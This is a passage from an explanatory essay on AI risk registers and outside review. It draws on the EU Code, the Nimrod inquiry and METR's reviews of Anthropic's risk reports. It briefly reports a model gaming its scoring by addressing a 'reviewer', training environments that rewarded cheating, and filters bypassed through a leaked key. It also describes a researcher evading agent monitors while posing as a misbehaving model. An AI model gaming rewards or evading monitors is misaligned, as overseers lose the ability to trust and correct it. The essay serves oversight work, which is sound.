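| Closed | The company has removed a specific cause, and a repeatable test confirms it | The cause returns |

The main difference between "accepted until a date" and "closed" is that an acceptance expires. The entry then goes back to open, and someone at the company has to give a reason to carry on. A closed entry stays closed until someone reopens it, so the company can carry on unless someone gives a reason to stop.

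For the water company entry, the acceptance might look like this (the details are again fictional):

| Field | Invented acceptance |
|---|---|
| Accepted by | Head of product, after review by the head of cyber safety, 12 May 2026 |
| Expires | 12 August 2026 |
| Conditions | Versions 3.1 and 3.2 only; filter version 7 at its standard setting on every route; cloud provider still checks identities |
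| Weekly check | Staff send a harmless message that the filter should block through every route, including contractors' and employees' accounts |
| Reopens early if | A condition fails; a new jailbreak works; someone finds a route that is not on the list; another developer reports a similar incident |
| If nobody renews it | The cloud route closes until someone does |

The weekly check takes little effort, and it tests whether the filter is running, which a jailbreak test on the main product does not. It could have exposed Anthropic's gap within days if somebody had put the contractor platforms on the list of routes. It would miss any route that everyone had forgotten, so the company also has to compare the list with its records of who has access to the models.

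Some controls need an even shorter renewal period. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed before every hacking evaluation, and to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access. It also asks them to confirm that each task can be solved, because models given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. A register entry accepting the isolation of a test environment therefore has to be renewed for each evaluation.

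If expiry dates force frequent reviews and nothing ever changes, people will start to renew entries without reading them. A company can reduce this by requiring at least one new piece of evidence for each renewal, such as a fresh jailbreak test or a list of the past quarter's incidents. It could also give longer terms to entries whose conditions rarely change. What happens at expiry matters too, because a company will find a way to renew an entry if its main product would otherwise shut down. For this reason, the invented acceptance closes only one route, and even that would annoy the cloud provider's customers.

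### Borrowing an earlier acceptance

A developer that releases several models a year will not want to start every entry from scratch. The EU Code lets it rely on earlier work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model for a given risk. Appendix 2 sets out the conditions for counting as a safe reference model and for counting as similarly safe or safer.

A safe reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and its Model Report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out. The company must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The newer model must also meet the three conditions on scenarios, benchmark scores and known differences. If all this holds, the company has lighter duties,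 such as not having to use outside evaluators for that risk.

Inheritance also appears outside the Code. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) set conditions under which the same assessment would cover a later model, and counted Claude Opus 4.1 as covered. This makes sense for a small update, because repeating months of work on a nearly identical model would take staff away from models that need it.

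The approach has several weak points, starting with the benchmarks. If the reference model already scores 100%, a much more capable successor can't score higher, so it passes. The result also depends on which benchmark is used. Model 2 scores only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, with wide error bars. But on a test of how well a model could replace the company's researchers, thezvi reports 62.8% for Model 2 and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable. A company that looked only at the index could have argued that the two were about the same.

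The condition on known differences is easier to meet the less a developer has studied the new model, because one that has done little testing can truthfully say that it knows of no difference that would disqualify the model. The Code calls for a safety margin here too, but again gives no figure.

Small differences can also add up. If each model in a series may score two points more than the last, the eleventh could score 20 points more than the first without any large step. The Code limits this because a model that inherited its acceptance has not gone through the full assessment, so it shouldn't serve as the next reference. A company can apply the same rule in its register by always naming the model it actually assessed.

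Entries that rely on an earlier model's rating also inherit its errors. Anthropic's February rating for known weapons was too low because the company had missed a route. Any later model that had relied on that rating would have had the same mistake in its entry. Under Appendix 2, if a reference model loses its status, the company has up to six months, a long time in this field, to find another one or put the newer model through the full process. A register that links each inherited entry to its source can at least flag all of them on the day that source is reopened.

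### Entries that do close

Some entries close easily. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key (a password that lets software use the model) and had used models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, which ran without filters to block biological content for about two weeks of the time they had access. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and ended the access the same day.

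An entry for that particular flaw can close. The cause and the fix are known, staff can retry the old method and see that it fails, and no uncorrected copies remain elsewhere because the system belongs to Anthropic. An entry for a product feature can also close. For example, if a developer's app lets the model run programs on users' computers and the company removes that function from every version of the app, the entry can close, although it should reopen if the function comes back. These cases are similar to hazard 16 in the European train signalling log, which engineers closed with a numbered change to the specification.

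An entry for a flaw in a model's behaviour is harder to close, even when the flaw looks just as specific. In February 2026, while Mythos Preview was still in training, Anthropic noticed that it had started to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that did not mention a reviewer. The company took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its scoring system. It discarded three days of training and changed the environments where the model had learned the habit.

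That dealt with one habit in one training run, but the underlying cause, tasks that reward cheating, was much more widespread. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could be used again. Human reviewers had also dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer than they should have been. In a register, those warnings would be entries cancelled by mistake, so a dismissed warning needs a recorded reason as much as a closed hazard does.

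When a flawed training environment rewards cheating, it is probably best to record the problem in two entries. A narrow entry covers that environment and closes when staff have fixed it and repeated the test. A broader entry, "training rewards cheating", is accepted until a set date and lists the narrow entries as evidence. If new narrow entries keep appearing at the same rate, the broad risk isn't falling, however quickly staff close them.

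The percentage of closed entries can give a misleading picture of a company's progress. A register with 200 closed software flaws and 12 accepted cyberattack scenarios is 94% closed, but nearly all the catastrophic risk is in those 12 scenarios. A board that sees only the percentage might reasonably conclude that the work is almost finished.

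## How can outsiders check a register?

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped close to a very hot pipe, in a part of the aircraft without a fire suppression system. The aircraft's safety case already listed this hazard as H73.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, explains what happened to H73. According to its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first part of the work and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. A Ministry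 of Defence team then rated the outstanding hazards and classed H73 as "Tolerable". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE apologised unreservedly for failing to apply its own procedures properly.

Outsiders would have needed a different check at each stage. In 2004, they could have seen that the work was unfinished by counting the open entries. After the ministry's team rated those entries, the count would have looked much better, and outsiders would have had to ask whether fuel next to a hot pipe was tolerable.

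Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he added that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. He also complained that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process and ignore the substance. A former railway inspector had similarly told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that railway audits "tended to chase paper trails".

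An outsider who checks only the entries in a register, however carefully, can't find the hazards that are missing from it. *MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on aircraft safety cases, includes a worked example claiming that flying orders mitigate the hazards. That claim holds only if every credible hazard has been identified, so the manual requires a justification for that assumption elsewhere in the safety case.

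Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep the records. He recommended one concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, owned by the regulator and backed by a single risk register, with front-line staff playing a major part in writing it. In *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations.

### When the rating itself misleads

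Many registers rate risks with a matrix of likelihood and severity, which the EU Code allows. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

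Suppose a company counts a probability above 50% or damage above €50 million as high. It rates a risk "low" if neither is high and "medium" if one is. A 40% chance of losing €40 million is then a low risk, and a 10% chance of losing €60 million is a medium one. But the expected loss is €16 million for the first and €6 million for the second, so a company that followed its ratings would first address the risk with the smaller expected loss.

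Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when the likelier harms tend to be the milder ones. Many lists of AI risks probably have this pattern, because they include both common, limited harms and rare catastrophes. Outsiders can't detect the error from the colours of the grid alone, so they should ask for the underlying estimates, even rough ones, which would let them find it with a calculator. For a catastrophic hazard like H73, they should check the likelihood most closely, because a low likelihood is usually what makes such a hazard appear tolerable.

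### METR's review of the automated research rating

The most detailed published check on an AI developer's risk rating is probably METR's review of the "very low" rating for automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR reduced Anthropic's argument to roughly three steps:

1. AI research is a good early indicator of automation in other fields.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
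3. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

Most of Anthropic's tests were saturated, so it based the second step mainly on its survey of 16 staff. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff, some results of its monitoring for faster AI research, and an internal review of the report. METR could also use what it had learned from an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report, including five passages that the public version left out.

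The survey questions mattered most. Staff had to say whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 0.1%. The survey's title and opening line also told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the company's next safety level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

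Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic sent those five direct messages, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) treated this as a significant problem because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations. The follow-ups could also only lower the total, because Anthropic apparently didn't ask whether anyone who answered "unlikely" had misunderstood the question.

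METR found gaps in the other steps too. Anthropic had not explicitly argued that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in other fields, such as biology. Ruling out full automation also doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

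METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, but it agreed that the risk was very low. It based its agreement on its own measurements of what Opus 4.6 could do, and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a risky field of science. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's original report.

The argument from months of public use is uncomfortably similar to the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". It is somewhat stronger here because METR combined it with measurements, and because people would probably notice if a model took over a whole field of research, whereas a design flaw in an aircraft can stay hidden for decades. But the argument covers only models that have been in use for a while. METR began its review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had Claude Mythos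 Preview, which the review did not cover.

METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one participant had never directly answered and to add the word "modest" to the description of the improved tools. It therefore published a second version of its review without the two criticisms those corrections would address. Neither correction adds evidence, and METR reached the same verdict in both versions. It recommended a larger, more neutral survey with an option such as "very unlikely" (below 1%), along with other indicators, such as how much Anthropic spends on AI research.

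Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way. METR wants Anthropic's control over future reviews to be limited to redactions.

### How the 2025 pilot compares

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the organisations using them.

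| | 2025 pilot | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 |
| What METR saw | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers and interviews | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, monitoring results, internal review |
| Main evidence | Tests of the models' abilities and goals, plus monitoring | Survey of 16 staff |
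| Did the evidence support the rating? | Yes, though some steps may have been overconfident | No |
| Did METR accept the rating? | Yes | Yes, because of outside evidence |

In the pilot, METR used an "assurance checklist" to ask Anthropic to confirm assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It could not publish the answers, so readers know the questions but have to trust METR's account of the rest.

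METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably do so on complex tasks. METR thought simple misaligned reasoning might never appear in the text the model writes while it works, so the tests might not detect it. But METR considered this unlikely, and did not think it led to significant risk given the model's limited abilities.

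The biggest difference was timing. METR saw drafts of the pilot report, and Anthropic revised them in response. An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues and the final one listed 12, some of them new. In 2026, METR started its review after Anthropic had published its report. A reviewer who starts late may get little more than better wording, because there is less chance to ask for better evidence.

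METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in both of its reviews, but two reviews by one organisation are not enough to tell how often outside review would overturn a rating. Outside review is still largely at the developer's discretion. Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic aims to have outsiders review its Risk Reports. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request a review of the August report, according to thezvi.

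### Other ways of looking inside

Each way of checking a register can find some mistakes and will miss others.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office reads unredacted Model Reports | Missing evidence; a risk that one company lists and another omits | A risk that every company omits; most problems before release |
| Independent evaluators test the model | Ability ratings that are too low; weak tests | Faults in products or access routes that they never see |
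| An auditor checks the register by law | Expired acceptances; tests that nobody ran; owners who don't know they are owners | A bad criterion that everyone followed correctly |
| An evaluator works inside the company | Controls that work less well than the register claims | Anything outside the systems the company opens up |
| Companies report on internal use in one format | Models in heavy use before release; large differences between companies | False or incomplete answers |

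The AI Office can compare reports from several companies, which no developer can do. This is the best available way to find missing entries, although it would not reveal gaps that companies share because they copied each other's lists.

Independent evaluators can make similar comparisons if companies cooperate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of the risk that AI agents would go rogue inside the companies developing them. METR (2026) reports that the companies let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control over that report. The formal assessment lasted a month, so it could easily miss a problem that arose later.

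Companies couldn't decline legally required audits, which would go further than California's disclosure rules. But an audit can still miss problems if the auditor doesn't run the right checks. Anthropic's filter tests would have looked like a well-documented control on paper, but an auditor who also sent a forbidden request through the contractors' platforms would have found that the filters were off.

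An evaluator inside the company can do this kind of practical check. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher posed as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat.

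This result belongs in the register, and the entry should change to reflect it. "Internal monitoring" is a reasonable control against sabotage as long as models plan in writing and the company monitors what they write. The entry should state that assumption, because otherwise it would look the same after the assumption failed.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a standard report on internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) points out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Under the proposal, a developer would write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue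 in the report that this use is safe. One format would serve California's law, New York's law and the EU Code.

A common format would make companies easier to compare and save them from writing three reports. It would also cover the period when the summer's escapes from test environments happened. However, Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that reports can generally focus on the most capable or highest-risk internal model, and the company would decide which model that is. Companies would also write the reports themselves, so a regulator would still need evaluators or auditors to test the answers.

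### What to publish and what to hide

Publishing the invented water company entry before the new filter was in place would show attackers which route still ran the older one. UNISIG can publish its log for European train signalling in full partly because the log mostly concerns faults, rather than attackers who could exploit the information.

Competitors could learn from a register too. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic redacted details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that could increase the risk of misuse, or that was too commercially sensitive for the public benefit to justify publishing it.

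A trusted reader can make this secrecy less of a problem. METR compared the full text with the public one and assessed how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were good, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions justified on balance. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise the hidden evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than its predecessor, and Anthropic added some of this to the public report. Readers still didn't get the figure, but they learned that an estimate existed and that an outsider had seen it.

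Evidence that a company leaves out is harder to assess than a marked redaction. The automated research section relied heavily on non-public material but contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out. The omitted material included the survey's wording, which would have been of little use to an attacker or a competitor. Anyone who saw that the lowest answer was "below 50%" could have found the main flaw without METR's help.

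Anthropic also withheld one whole appendix of the February report, including its title. Readers can't tell which of the report's claims depend on it, so they don't know how much to trust each claim. A company could avoid this by stating, for each redaction, which entry it affects and whether an outsider has read the redacted text.

A company could sensibly publish each entry's general title, status, dates, acceptance criterion and owner's role. It could share the success rates for particular routes, the test prompts and the details of its monitoring only with regulators and reviewers, then publish more of them after fixing the weakness. Maheshwari and colleagues similarly propose that indicators of insider threats go mainly to regulators in confidence.

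Publishing a register can also make it less candid. Staff who expect journalists and lawyers to read an entry may leave out "we don't know whether this works", which is often the most useful thing in it. The public version should therefore probably be a separate summary, and an outsider should check that it matches the internal register.

### Do registers reduce harm?

There is very little direct evidence that keeping a hazard log or risk register reduces harm in any industry. Most of the support comes from the judgement of experienced practitioners and from accident inquiries. Despite the failings he found, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the Nimrod's fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230. His conclusion is careful, but it concerns one accident and was made with hindsight. The same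 accident also shows that a bad safety case can give people false confidence.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson reviewed the literature on safety cases and found that most papers offered opinions or instructions, with little data on whether safety cases work.

It is hard to tell whether registers prevent accidents, partly because the accidents are rare. Suppose a fleet has one fatal fire every ten years on average, and a good register would halve that rate. The chance of a decade without a fatal fire would be about 37% without the register and 61% with it, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that the register worked. Industries also tend to adopt registers along with new regulators, equipment and training, often after a disaster, which makes it hard to say what caused any improvement.

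There is better evidence for outside inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared California workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with similar workplaces they had not chosen. The chosen workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But the study covers ordinary workplace injuries, which are common enough to count. Its inspectors also knew how to recognize hazards such as a missing guard rail, and nobody has comparable experience with frontier models.

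Outsiders could still gather some evidence about AI registers without waiting for a catastrophe. After each incident or near miss, they could check whether the hazard was already in the company's register and how the company had rated it. The Nimrod's hazard was listed but wrongly rated. In the case of Anthropic's filters, the first Risk Report did not cover the route. A company that kept misrating hazards would need a different remedy from one that kept missing them.

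Outsiders could check whether a register listed a problem before it caused an incident, but only if nobody could add entries afterward. A company could deposit a sealed, dated copy of its register with a regulator every month, and the regulator would open it only after an incident. Attackers and competitors would learn nothing from the sealed copies. After a few dozen incidents, these checks would also begin to show how often companies had identified the problem beforehand.
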